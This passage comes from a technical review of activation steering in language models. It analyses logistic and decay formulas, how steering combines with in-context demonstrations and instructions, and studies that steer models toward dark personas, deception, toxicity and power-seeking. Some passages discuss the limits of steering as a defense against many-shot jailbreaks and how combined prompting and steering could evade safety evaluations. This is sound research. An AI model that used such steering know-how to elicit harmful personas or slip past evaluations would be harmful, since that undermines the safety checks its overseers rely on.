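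It also leaves out a step that the persona experiments depend on. If the logits were linear in the steered hidden state, as in the simplified model, a vector would shift Yes against No by the same amount on every question. Because the persona questions are balanced between the two answers, gains on one half would tend to be offset by losses on the other. A persona vector can work only if later layers combine it with the content of the question. This may be why Bigelow and colleagues found that steering worked at only one or a few layers, all well before the output, such as layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

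### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models. They trained the smallest themselves, a one-layer network with 9 million parameters. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, they averaged the activations over 500 texts that another model wrote to express it, and subtracted the average over 500 contrasting texts.

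The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared across models and concepts. At a very large magnitude, the most probable next tokens were often recognizable words for the concept, such as "murderous" and "terror" for evil or "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. The theory was less accurate about which tokens dominated. They were generally the ones with the most extreme M when steering was applied in the final layer, but not when it was applied in the middle of the network, where the readout is no longer linear.

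To measure the probability of a whole concept, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every magnitude and used Gemma 3 12B as a judge of whether each text expressed the concept. The resulting curves were mostly sigmoidal. In the appendix, which covers more models, concepts and layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". The curves were less regular for lying than for joy, and for early layers than for later ones. Some failures occurred because steering made punctuation marks the most probable tokens. In another, the curve for evil in the smaller Gemma model rose early, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of the early spike.

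The theory also predicts that in a model that fits its training text perfectly, any steering makes the predictions worse on average, and that for small m the increase in loss is proportional to m². On a million tokens of web text, the loss had its minimum near m = 0 and curved upward on both sides. This agrees with the belief account, since changing a prior that already suits ordinary text can only make the predictions worse. Small magnitudes add relatively little loss for the shift they produce, because halving m halves the shift in log-odds but cuts the added loss to about a quarter.

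### Where the sigmoid ends

For Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues report a sigmoidal response for m between −3 and 3 on the three dark personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism). On the two personas that deny morality or meaning in life, the range is only −1.5 to 1.5. They chose to discuss the range where belief changes monotonically, so the sigmoid partly results from that choice.

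The spacing of the measurements also makes it very hard to distinguish a logistic function from another S-shaped curve, though the data are enough to show that the effect tapers off. The researchers tested m in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, where they describe the effect as approximately linear. Outside that interval, they tested only ±1.5, ±2, ±2.5, ±3, ±5 and ±10. For the two nihilistic personas, only two of the tested magnitudes within the stated range lie beyond the nearly linear stretch.

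At larger steering magnitudes, the persona-matching probability drifts to 0.5, even when the prompt contains many demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as a breakdown of the linear representation hypothesis. The breakdown occurs at larger magnitudes for narcissism, which also responds less to small magnitudes and needs more demonstrations. They suggest that this persona's signal may be weaker.

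Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the limit of large m, a transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt, which helps explain why the limit is 0.5. The transformer rescales its hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits. As m grows, m·d becomes much larger than everything else in the hidden state, so after rescaling only the direction of d remains. On the balanced questions, a model whose answers don't depend on the question scores one half on average, like the earlier model that always answers No. A score of 0.5 at extreme magnitudes therefore doesn't mean that the model is undecided between two personas.

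The measure also affects whether a curve appears to collapse. The judge used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a model that only repeated "murderous" would have received the top score for evil. Bas and Novak (2025) used a stricter measure in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors with magnitudes from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for the trait, coherence and relevance. The trait score rose at first, peaked at low to moderate magnitudes and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout.

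### A formula that includes the collapse

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extended the logistic formula to cover large magnitudes. They assume that the hidden states of ordinary text lie near a curved surface, and that the later layers become less reliable as steering pushes a state away from it. A validity-decay factor D, between 0 and 1, represents this loss of reliability:

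log-odds = (a·m + β)·D(m) + b′

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−r)

Here β is the unsteered hidden state's contribution, b′ is a constant offset, and m₀ is the magnitude at which the steered state lies closest to the surface. L sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and r sets how fast it drops. When D is close to 1, the formula reduces to the straight line of Bigelow and colleagues.

The next table uses the made-up values a = 2, β = −4, b′ = 0, m₀ = 0, L = 25 and r = 1.

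| m | Log-odds without decay | D(m) | Log-odds with decay | Probability with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.00 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.96 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 96 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.72 |

D multiplies β as well as a·m, so it shrinks whatever the hidden state already encoded about the persona, including the effect of demonstrations. This fits the finding that even long prompts can't prevent the drift to chance. Steering at large magnitudes is no longer a pure change of prior, because it also weakens the evidence.

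Xu and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, steering in the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues. They compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one that fit the concept and one that didn't, using questions about psychopathy, a power-seeking dataset and ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark. As m moved away from zero, the log-odds first changed linearly, then entered a transitional region where the trend changed, and finally flattened in a convergence region. Scaling fine-tuned weights by m gave similarly shaped curves.

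For difference-in-means vectors, the fitted formula had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.95 to 0.98 on Qwen. For the other methods, the lowest R² on any dataset was 0.83. These values are less impressive than they look. m₀, L and r can each differ between positive and negative m, so the formula has nine adjustable parameters to fit a smooth curve in one variable, compared with two for the straight line.

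Predicting new questions is a harder test. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula on the training questions and applied it unchanged to the test questions. For difference-in-means vectors, the R² for power-seeking was 0.99 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For psychopathy, it was 0.86 in Qwen but −0.14 in Gemma, which is worse than predicting the average log-odds at every magnitude. Refitting the constants on Gemma's test questions raised the R² to 0.89, so the shape of the curve carried over better than the constants did.

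### Weak vectors and strong ones

A formula can describe the shape of a vector's effect well even if the effect is small. Xu and colleagues also counted how many of 100 psychopathy test questions each steered model answered in character:

| Vector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Difference in means | 53% | 55% |
| Trained on example answers (SFT) | 97% | 97% |
| Trained on preferences between answers (RePS) | 98% | 88% |
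| Trained to preserve coherence as well (SPLIT) | 99% | 98% |

Bigelow and colleagues found large effects with the same type of vector in the same layers of the same models, but they measured them differently. An unsteered model in their belief experiments rarely gives the psychopathic answer, so its score should be near zero, not 50%. A score of exactly 50% in both models suggests that they may have given the same answer to every question. Counting answers also hides changes in probability. If steering raises the probability of a persona-matching answer from 2% to 40%, the log-odds rise by 3.5, but the model still prefers the other answer. Both results are compatible with a real shift that is too small to reverse most answers.

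The trained vectors matter more for the theory. A researcher adds them to the hidden state in the same way as the difference in means, but they shift the answers strongly, so the weak result isn't a limit on what one added direction can do. The difference in means points only partly along such a direction. In the derivation's notation, a = w·d, so a long vector can still have a small a if it is nearly perpendicular to w.

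How well steering works also depends on the kind of concept. Bas and Novak compared steering with a plain instruction to adopt the behavior. On a 100-point scale, steering scored 91 and the instruction 88 for personality traits, and 71 and 69 for misaligned behaviors such as deception. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51, while the instruction scored 89. They conclude that steering can amplify dispositions but has trouble supplying knowledge that isn't already active. Steering that only changed the prior should be able to select Marie Curie as readily as a prompt does, provided the model has such a persona. This suggests that a persona with a biography isn't a single quantity that one vector can increase.

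### Inputs that respond in reverse

The derivation implies that a vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every input. But *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect varied greatly between inputs. In many datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behavior on almost half of the inputs, which the paper calls anti-steerability. Many behaviors hardly responded to steering.

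A year later, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) confirmed the pattern with 250 training examples and 500 evaluation examples per dataset. Every type of training prompt produced vectors with a positive average effect. Yet 29% to 43% of the examples moved in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type, and about half did so in the six datasets hardest to steer. The paper measured differences between logits, so the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1 can't explain these results. The claim that the shift is the same for every input is therefore not literally true for these vectors.

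Part of the problem may be what the vectors contain. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* traces some of the variation to spurious factors, including a tendency of models to be easier to steer toward particular answers. If a vector mainly pushes toward one answer option, and that option fits the behavior in half of the examples, the vector will move the other half the wrong way, a share close to the worst reported. Bigelow and colleagues use data with a balance of Yes and No answers, which should remove most of this component. Their results might therefore contain fewer reversals, but they don't report the effect of steering on individual questions.

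Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict which behaviors are steerable. The study used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets from the collection that also supplied the persona questions. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the two sets of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Seven types of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but had similar average success. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behavior poorly.

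Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviors (correlation −0.045). The two findings may be compatible, because they rest on different measures of separation. Braun uses a discriminability index, which divides the distance between the two averages by the spread of the activations. Bas and Novak use the distance alone, which can be large even when the individual activations overlap heavily.

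The best available defense of the belief account is that it describes averages over many prompts, which can change smoothly even when individual questions respond differently. But reversals should still affect the average. Suppose that every question starts at log-odds of −2, that seven in ten gain 2 for each unit of m, and that the other three lose 1. The average probability is then 12% at m = 0, 36% at m = 1, 62% at m = 2 and 69% at m = 3, and it can never exceed 70%, whereas a logistic function approaches 100%. The level at which the average flattens, before the model breaks down, would therefore indicate whether a sizable share of the questions responds in reverse.

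### Overlapping and curved representations

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the variation between inputs is unavoidable. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. For a given input, the ideal steering direction runs from its current hidden state to one that expresses the concept fluently. A general-purpose vector deviates from this direction. The sideways part of the vector mixes the target concept with others, and it can help or hinder steering depending on the mixture already present in the input.

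To test this, Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B toward 100 concepts and gradually removed the sideways part. The target concept then appeared only at larger magnitudes, but the text also stayed coherent at larger magnitudes. They also compared pairs of inputs with similar ideal directions, and found that the models didn't start to express the concept at similar magnitudes for both inputs (correlation −0.034). They conclude that researchers can measure steerability in aggregate but can't predict it for an individual input.

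This second result is weaker evidence against a constant shift than the reversals are. An input that starts at log-odds of z reaches even odds at magnitude m = −z/a, so two inputs with the same a will switch at different magnitudes if they start at different log-odds. Overlap between concepts doesn't by itself make a vary either, because w·d is the same for every hidden state as long as the readout is linear. To show that the shift depends on the input, a study has to measure how fast the log-odds change with m, as the studies of reversed inputs did.

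Curvature causes a different problem for steering. Sarfati and colleagues found belief manifolds in Llama-3.2 that represent the mean of a normal distribution along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering in a straight line across this curve. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for a mean of 700 and a mean of 300, both with a standard deviation of 100. When steering had moved the predicted mean to 500, the predictions were much more spread out than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Steering along the curve shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

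The paper treats the extra spread as a distortion, which it is if the goal is a belief that the mean is 500. But a change of prior between two concepts would produce roughly the same spread. If a model gives equal weight to means of 300 and 700, its predictions average 500 with a standard deviation of about 224. Straight-line steering may therefore mix two hypotheses, whereas steering along the curve selects an intermediate one. The belief-dynamics model requires only mixing for a persona and its complement, but concepts that vary by degree need more than one number for each pair of endpoints.

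### Vectors computed after many demonstrations

If demonstrations and steering change the same belief, demonstrations might be a good source of steering vectors. Bigelow and colleagues tested this for psychopathy in Llama-3.1-8B. They usually compute the vector from a single question followed by Yes or No. For comparison, they placed up to 128 demonstrations before the question and recomputed it.

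The vector became much longer after the first demonstration and then, in most layers, grew slowly. Its direction also changed, with its cosine similarity to the single-question vector dropping sharply after one demonstration. The researchers then rescaled all the vectors to the length of the single-question vector, so that a given m moved the hidden state equally far. The vectors computed after demonstrations had a weaker effect than the single-question vector, although the effect grew slightly with the number of demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

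The rescaling explains some of this surprising result. The shift per unit of m is a = w·d, which depends on both the length of d and how well it lines up with the readout w. If a demonstration made the vector three times as long but halved its alignment, the vector would have one and a half times the original effect before rescaling and only half after. The experiment therefore shows that a smaller share of the difference demonstrations create lies along the direction that changes the answers, not that demonstrations move the model's belief less than a single question does. The rest of the difference may encode things such as the format of the prompt or the answers already given.

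The change of direction is harder to reconcile with one shared belief direction. In the simplest version of the account, demonstrations would push the hidden state further along the same line, so the vectors would differ mainly in length. But most of the change in direction occurs at the first demonstration, when belief in the persona has usually barely changed. To test whether the two kinds of vector still share a belief component, researchers could split the many-demonstration vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to the single-question vector, then steer with each separately. If only the parallel part changes the answers, the account still holds, with the perpendicular part treated as noise. If the perpendicular part also changes them, demonstrations and steering produce the same behavior through at least partly different mechanisms.

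## Combining demonstrations with a steering vector

If a prompt contains N demonstrations and a researcher also steers the model with magnitude m, the belief-update account adds both contributions to the log prior odds:

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

This is the formula for demonstrations when m = 0 and the formula for steering when N is fixed. No term contains both m and N, so neither contribution should depend on the size of the other.

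### How steering moves the threshold

Steering changes the threshold N*, the number of demonstrations at which the concept and its alternative are equally probable. Setting the log-odds to zero now gives

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The earlier example curve had b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and the three-number steering vector had a = 2. Together they give N*(m) = (4 − 2m)². The last column below shows the thresholds with no discount (α = 0), using γ = 0.25 so that the unsteered threshold is also 16.

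| m | Log-odds with no demonstrations | N* | N* without a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | 64 | 32 |
| −1 | −6 | 36 | 24 |
| 0 | −4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising m from 0 to 1 replaces 12 demonstrations, and raising it from 1 to 2 replaces only 4 more. Lowering m from 0 to −1 requires 20 extra demonstrations to compensate, and lowering it to −2 requires another 28. Each step shifts the log-odds by 2, but later demonstrations add less evidence, so it takes more of them to make up the same shift. If later demonstrations were not discounted, each step would be equivalent to 8 demonstrations.

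For small changes in m, the exchange rate at the threshold is

demonstrations per unit of steering = [a/(γ(1−α))]·N*^α

In the example, this is 4√N* demonstrations per unit, which is 16 when N* is 16 and 24 when N* is 36. Quoting a single number of demonstrations that a vector is equivalent to would be misleading unless α is close to zero.

The threshold formula applies only while a·m + b is zero or negative. At m = 3 in the example, the concept starts with log-odds of +2, so it is already the more probable one and there is no threshold to reach. The formula would still give (−2)² = 4, but this result is meaningless.

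Negative steering raises the threshold but never removes it, because N^(1−α) grows without limit when α is below 1. This matters if a developer wants to use a vector to defend against many-shot jailbreaks. To keep the threshold above 128 demonstrations in the example, m would have to be below about −3.7, which is already outside the range of −3 to 3 in which Bigelow and colleagues found a sigmoidal response for the dark personas.

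Multiplying a, b and γ by the same number greater than 1 makes the switch steeper but leaves every threshold unchanged, so the thresholds alone can't determine all four constants. Errors in the ratio in brackets also affect the predicted threshold more when α is large. If the ratio is 10% too high, N* is 21% too high at α = 0.5 but 61% too high at α = 0.8, where the exponent is 5.

### The joint experiment

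Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by varying N and m together. They used datasets for the three dark personas and the two nihilistic ones, each with 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement. They presented the demonstrations as earlier exchanges in a chat, then measured the probability of the persona's answer to one more question.

The researchers tested 25 values of N, covering every number from 0 to 8 and then spaced increasingly widely up to 128, and 33 values of m between −10 and 10. For each combination, they sampled 100 sequences of demonstrations, each with a random target question, for a total of 82,500 measurements per dataset and model. They ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits.

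They steered each model at a single layer. To choose it, they ran a smaller experiment on every second layer with m at −1, 0 and 1, and kept the layer where steering had the largest effect. The same layer worked best for all the datasets in a given model.

The fit used 29 of the 33 magnitudes, presumably leaving out ±5 and ±10, the extremes at which the models' behavior had broken down. With 25 values of N, this gives a grid of 725 cells. Each cell holds the average probability over 100 samples, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. For each dataset and model, the researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the 725 averages by minimizing the cross-entropy between the predicted and measured probabilities. Because the models adopted the personas quickly, many cells had probabilities close to 1. To keep these from dominating the fit, the researchers sorted the values of N into 15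 bins on a logarithmic scale and gave less weight to values in crowded bins.

They used tenfold cross-validation. In each fold, they held out all the cells for three neighboring magnitudes (two in one fold), fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the held-out cells.

### The map and the fit

The results form a map with the number of demonstrations on one axis and the steering magnitude on the other. The persona's answer is rare where there are few demonstrations and the vector pushes away from the persona. It is almost certain where there are many demonstrations and the vector pushes toward it. A curved boundary separates the two regions. The worked example gives a small version of such a map:

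| Demonstrations | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

Each column contains the same S-shaped curve, starting at a different point. The same probabilities also recur along the diagonals, since four demonstrations with m = 1 and 16 demonstrations with no steering both give log-odds of 0. In the real data, steering also shifted the learning curves, toward fewer demonstrations when it was positive and toward more when it was negative. With long prompts, the probability was near its ceiling at every magnitude in the range where steering works.

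The table below gives the correlations between the held-out predictions and the models' behavior. The persona rows are averages over the datasets. The threshold column compares the predicted N* with the number of demonstrations at which the measured probability crossed one half.

| Test | Correlation for behavior | Correlation for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
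| Qwen-2.5-7B, personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | Not reported |
| High-prior trait (openness) | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | Not reported |

The last two rows extend the test beyond personas that a model rarely adopts. A chat model already gives answers that fit a trait such as openness, so b starts high. According to the account, the trait should respond to steering in the same way from this higher starting point. Bigelow and colleagues report that the response curve keeps its shape, but that belief in such concepts sometimes rises more sharply, or levels off earlier, than the formula predicts.

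The sentiment task used sentences from financial news with the three sentiment labels rotated, so that the demonstrations consistently taught a wrong mapping. The steering vector was the difference in means between prompts with rotated labels and prompts with normal ones. This task involves no persona and has three possible answers instead of two, so the correlation of 0.96 suggests that the formula isn't specific to personas or to Yes-or-No questions.

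### How strong the test is

The fit could have failed, because a single value of a has to describe the effect of steering at all 25 prompt lengths, and a single pair of γ and α has to describe the evidence at all 29 magnitudes. If a vector had worked only in empty prompts, or had reversed its effect halfway along the curve, four constants could not have reproduced the map.

Cross-validation provides only limited evidence that the formula generalizes. Most of the magnitudes are only 0.1 apart, so when the researchers hold out the results for 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, they still fit the formula to those for 0.3 and 0.7 at every prompt length. Only the folds at the two ends of the range require extrapolation. Cross-validation mainly protects against overfitting, which is unlikely when four constants describe about 650 averages. The researchers never hold out a persona or a range of prompt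 lengths. Each new persona needs its own four constants, and the formula provides no way to derive them from a description of the persona.

A more demanding test could use the existing data. It would fit b, γ and α to the 25 unsteered cells and the parameter a to the cells without demonstrations, for a total of 53 cells in which at most one of the two methods is active. The formula would then have to predict the other 672 cells, where both are active. If the contributions add, these predictions should be about as accurate as the published ones. Another test would add a term proportional to m·N^(1−α) and check whether its fitted coefficient is close to zero.

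The correlations don't show whether the effects add. Suppose that steering weakens as the prompt gets longer, so that the shift per unit is 2/(1 + N/16) instead of 2. The shift is then half as large after 16 demonstrations and a fifth as large after 64, so the effects don't add. With 36 demonstrations and m = −1, the belief would be 80%, whereas the additive formula gives 50%. Yet across the 15 cells of the small map with m between −1 and 1, the probabilities from the two formulas correlate at 0.97. Refitting the additive formula's four constants could only improve its fit to such data.

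A correlation also depends on how much the data vary. A typical error of five percentage points gives a correlation of 0.98 if the measured probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only 0.87 if they have one of 10. The correlation for openness may therefore be lower because the trait starts high and has little room to rise, not because the errors are larger. The reverse applies to Llama-3.1-70B, whose map is mostly a plateau, so a formula can score well by placing the plateau's edge roughly correctly.

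The threshold correlations have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure accuracy. If the measured thresholds were 4, 8 and 16, predictions of 8, 16 and 32 would correlate perfectly with them. A developer who wants to know how many demonstrations a safeguard can withstand would find the typical error in N* more useful.

All of these figures are averages. Bigelow and colleagues compare them with studies of human judgment, in which the average over many people, or over repeated answers by one person, can be close to optimal even when single answers are not. The comparison is reasonable, but N* is then the number of demonstrations at which the average probability reaches one half, and the model may switch much earlier on particular prompts. The effect of a vector also varies between questions, and Braun found that adding in-context examples to the prompts used to build the vector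 hardly reduced this variation.

The correlations leave out phi-4-mini-instruct because they come only from models in which steering works. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent beliefs nonlinearly, that their recipe may have missed the right direction, or that the model may have no distinct representation of the persona. The formula could fit such a model well with a = 0, so a good fit wouldn't reveal that steering had failed.

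### Instructions combined with vectors

Other researchers have combined prompts with steering vectors, but their prompts were mostly instructions, not a growing number of demonstrations. The same framework should cover an instruction if it is treated as a fixed piece of evidence, whose log Bayes factor would replace γN^(1−α). *Steer Like the LLM* reports results for no intervention, for each method alone and for both together, which allows a rough check of additivity.

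Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested whether models followed formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections. Their "constant" method adds the same learned vector at every token of the response. Their token-specific method also uses one direction, but calculates how strongly to apply it from each hidden state. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed. The last column shows the percentage expected if the two methods' separate effects on the log-odds added up.

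| Vector and model | Neither | Vector only | Instruction only | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 71.9 |
| Constant, Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 74.2 | 67.0 |
| Constant, Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 61.8 | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| Constant, Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 87.8 |
| Token-specific, Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
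| Token-specific, Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 | 95.4 |
| Token-specific, Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 | 97.4 |
| Token-specific, Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 |

The combination beats the instruction alone in all eight rows, but the effects don't add in a consistent way. The token-specific vectors are strong on their own, but they shift the log-odds less than half as far when added to an instruction, so their combinations always fall short of the additive prediction. Three of the four constant vectors exceed that prediction, because they do almost nothing on their own but help once the prompt has stated the format.

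Neither pattern is decisive, because these percentages are averages over twelve types of instruction. Suppose that Phi-3-mini can't follow 10% of the instructions no matter how it is prompted or steered. If the effects add exactly on the rest, the combination should reach 88.6%, close to the 89.8% that Heyman and Vandeputte measured. A limit on how many instructions the model can follow can therefore be mistaken for interference between the demonstrations and the steering vector.

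Averaging can also produce the opposite illusion. A model that meets 12% of the instructions without seeing them may use a few of the formats often and the others almost never. If a rare format has log-odds of −6, the vector adds 1 and the instruction adds 7, then the vector alone raises the format's probability from 0.2% to 0.7%, which hardly changes the average. After the instruction, the vector raises the probability from 73% to 88%. Researchers would have to record the log-odds of each answer separately to distinguish true interactions from these effects.

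*Steer Like the LLM* also compares how a prompt and a vector change the hidden states. Heyman and Vandeputte subtracted the hidden states of an unprompted model from those of a model told to be sycophantic, using the same response text for both. The instruction changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering changes them equally at every token. At the steered layer, single-layer vectors moved the hidden states further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. In later layers, the steered and prompted hidden states became more similar. These results are compatible with a shared belief that forms in the later layers, but they mean that a prompt does not simply add the usual steering vector.

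*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) offers some evidence that demonstrations combine additively inside the network. It studies function vectors, which are summaries of a task that researchers extract from the outputs of certain attention heads. The function vector for a prompt with several demonstrations is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual demonstrations. If demonstrations combine this way, a steering vector could plausibly act as another term in the sum. However, the weights depend on the prompt, because attention shifts toward the demonstrations that best identify the task, and the evidence comes from toy tasks that map one item to another.

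### Saturation and apparent synergy

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compares difference-in-means vectors, an established prompting method, and the two combined as ways to move 14 models toward and away from the five traits of a standard personality test. GPT-5.1 rated the models' short answers to questions about what they would do in a given situation. The combined method's scores reached the top of the rating scale. It beat both methods in 13 of the 14 models, by 5.6% to 21.9% over prompting and by 3.3% to 26.7% over steering. In the remaining model, the smallest Gemma 3, steering alone had hardly worked.

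The score runs from 2 to 10, and a model that answers identically in both directions scores 6. For Qwen3-1.7B, steering scored 9.2, prompting 8.1 and the combination 9.6. The separate gains over 6 are 3.2 and 2.1 points, which can't simply add because the total would be 11.3, above the maximum. If we treat the score's position between 2 and 10 as a probability and add the log-odds instead, the predicted score is 9.7, close to the observed 9.6. This conversion is crude, since the score is an average of ratings, and so close to the maximum many other rules would predict a similar score. Blas and colleagues used each vector only at its best strength, so their results give one point per model rather than a curve.

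*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) varied the steering strength, using 11 magnitudes from −5 to 5 as 13 models summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. In the combined condition, the prompt encouraged the target property at positive magnitudes and discouraged it at negative ones. In Gemma 12B, the combination moved the average sentiment of the summaries to about ±0.5 at magnitudes of ±0.5. Steering alone produced a similar change at about ±1.5. At that level of sentiment, adding the prompt therefore had about the same effect as increasing the steering magnitude by one.

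Braun and colleagues call this advantage synergistic and note that it shrinks at larger magnitudes. It could arise without any interaction between the prompt and the steering. If a prompt shifts an S-shaped curve sideways by a constant amount, the vertical gap between the two curves is large in the middle and small near the ends. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which compares steering in chat with steering in AI agents, likewise notes that a ratio of effects becomes uninformative near a ceiling, while the horizontal distance between two curves can still be estimated. Checking whether the prompt is equivalent to the same amount of steering at several levels of sentiment would test for additivity in the summaries.

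The results for toxicity look even more like synergy. In Llama 3B, toxic summaries became much more common at moderate magnitudes only when the prompt also asked for them. Additive log-odds can explain this too. If a behavior starts at log-odds of −6 and the prompt and the vector each add 3, its probability is 0.2% with neither, 4.7% with one and 50% with both. Safety evaluations that test prompts and steering separately could miss this combined effect. At high magnitudes, the summaries began to contain invented facts and then degenerated into repeated words, which limits how strongly one can steer.

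Some studies test demonstrations and steering only separately, so they can't show whether the effects add. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 16 and, in other experiments, the steering strength. For broad targets, a few demonstrations gave most of the benefit, while for narrow ones more demonstrations sometimes hurt. Moderate steering strengths gave the best balance between expressing the concept and writing well. Because adding demonstrations or steering more strongly can make results worse, the formula covers only the range where both methods still work as intended.

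The account should also hold for evidence that isn't a list of demonstrations. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues steered a model toward happiness or sadness while it read a story. Steering changed the estimated beliefs throughout the story, and the change varied systematically with the steering magnitude. But the estimates came from a linear probe on the hidden states rather than from the model's answers. Adding a vector to a layer shifts the output of a linear probe on that layer by a constant, whether or not the model's behavior changes, so this is weaker evidence than the persona experiments.

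### When the prompt and the vector disagree

If the contributions of a prompt and a steering vector add, the vector can cancel a prompt that points the other way, and the larger contribution determines the output. Rahman, Guha and Menon tested this on three models that write code in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026). They built difference-in-means vectors for five pairs of alternatives, such as Python and C++, or the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy. They then prompted for one alternative while steering toward the other.

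The vectors often overrode the request, more reliably for common choices such as Python and NumPy than for rarer ones such as CuPy, Boost and Seaborn. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the strongest but most lopsided response, and Llama-3.1-8B had a more moderate one. Without any request, the models already preferred the common alternatives.

Under the additive formula, the model's default preference produces this asymmetry even if the vectors are equally strong in both directions. Suppose a model favors NumPy over CuPy with log-odds of 3, a request shifts the log-odds by 4, and the vector shifts them by 6. Steering toward NumPy against a request for CuPy gives NumPy log-odds of 3 − 4 + 6 = 5, a probability of over 99%. Steering toward CuPy against a request for NumPy gives CuPy log-odds of −3 − 4 + 6 = −1, a probability of 27%.

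Rarer libraries may also have weaker vectors, perhaps because the models were trained on less code that uses them. That would mean a smaller a, whereas the default preference is part of b. Rahman and colleagues varied the strength systematically for only one pair, Matplotlib and Seaborn, in one model. The steering effect grew with strength, but at high strengths the code became repetitive or incomplete. With full curves for the other pairs, one could separate the two explanations, because a lower b shifts the curve sideways while a smaller a makes it less steep.

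## Whether the sudden shifts are phase transitions

Bigelow and colleagues describe their results in terms from physics, calling the map over prompt length and steering magnitude a phase diagram and the curve across it a phase boundary. They write that slight changes to a prompt or a steering vector can shift behavior suddenly and dramatically. But their belief-dynamics model doesn't predict a phase transition in the strict physical sense, in which a language model could show no sign of a persona just before the boundary and adopt it fully just after.

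### Phase transitions and crossovers

When water boils at constant pressure, its density drops abruptly at one temperature. Physicists analyze such changes using the free energy, which they calculate from a sum of exponentials, one for each possible state of the system. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) locates phase transitions at points where the free energy is singular, meaning that it or one of its derivatives jumps or diverges. The first derivative jumps at a first-order transition, such as boiling, and is continuous but has a kink at a second-order transition.

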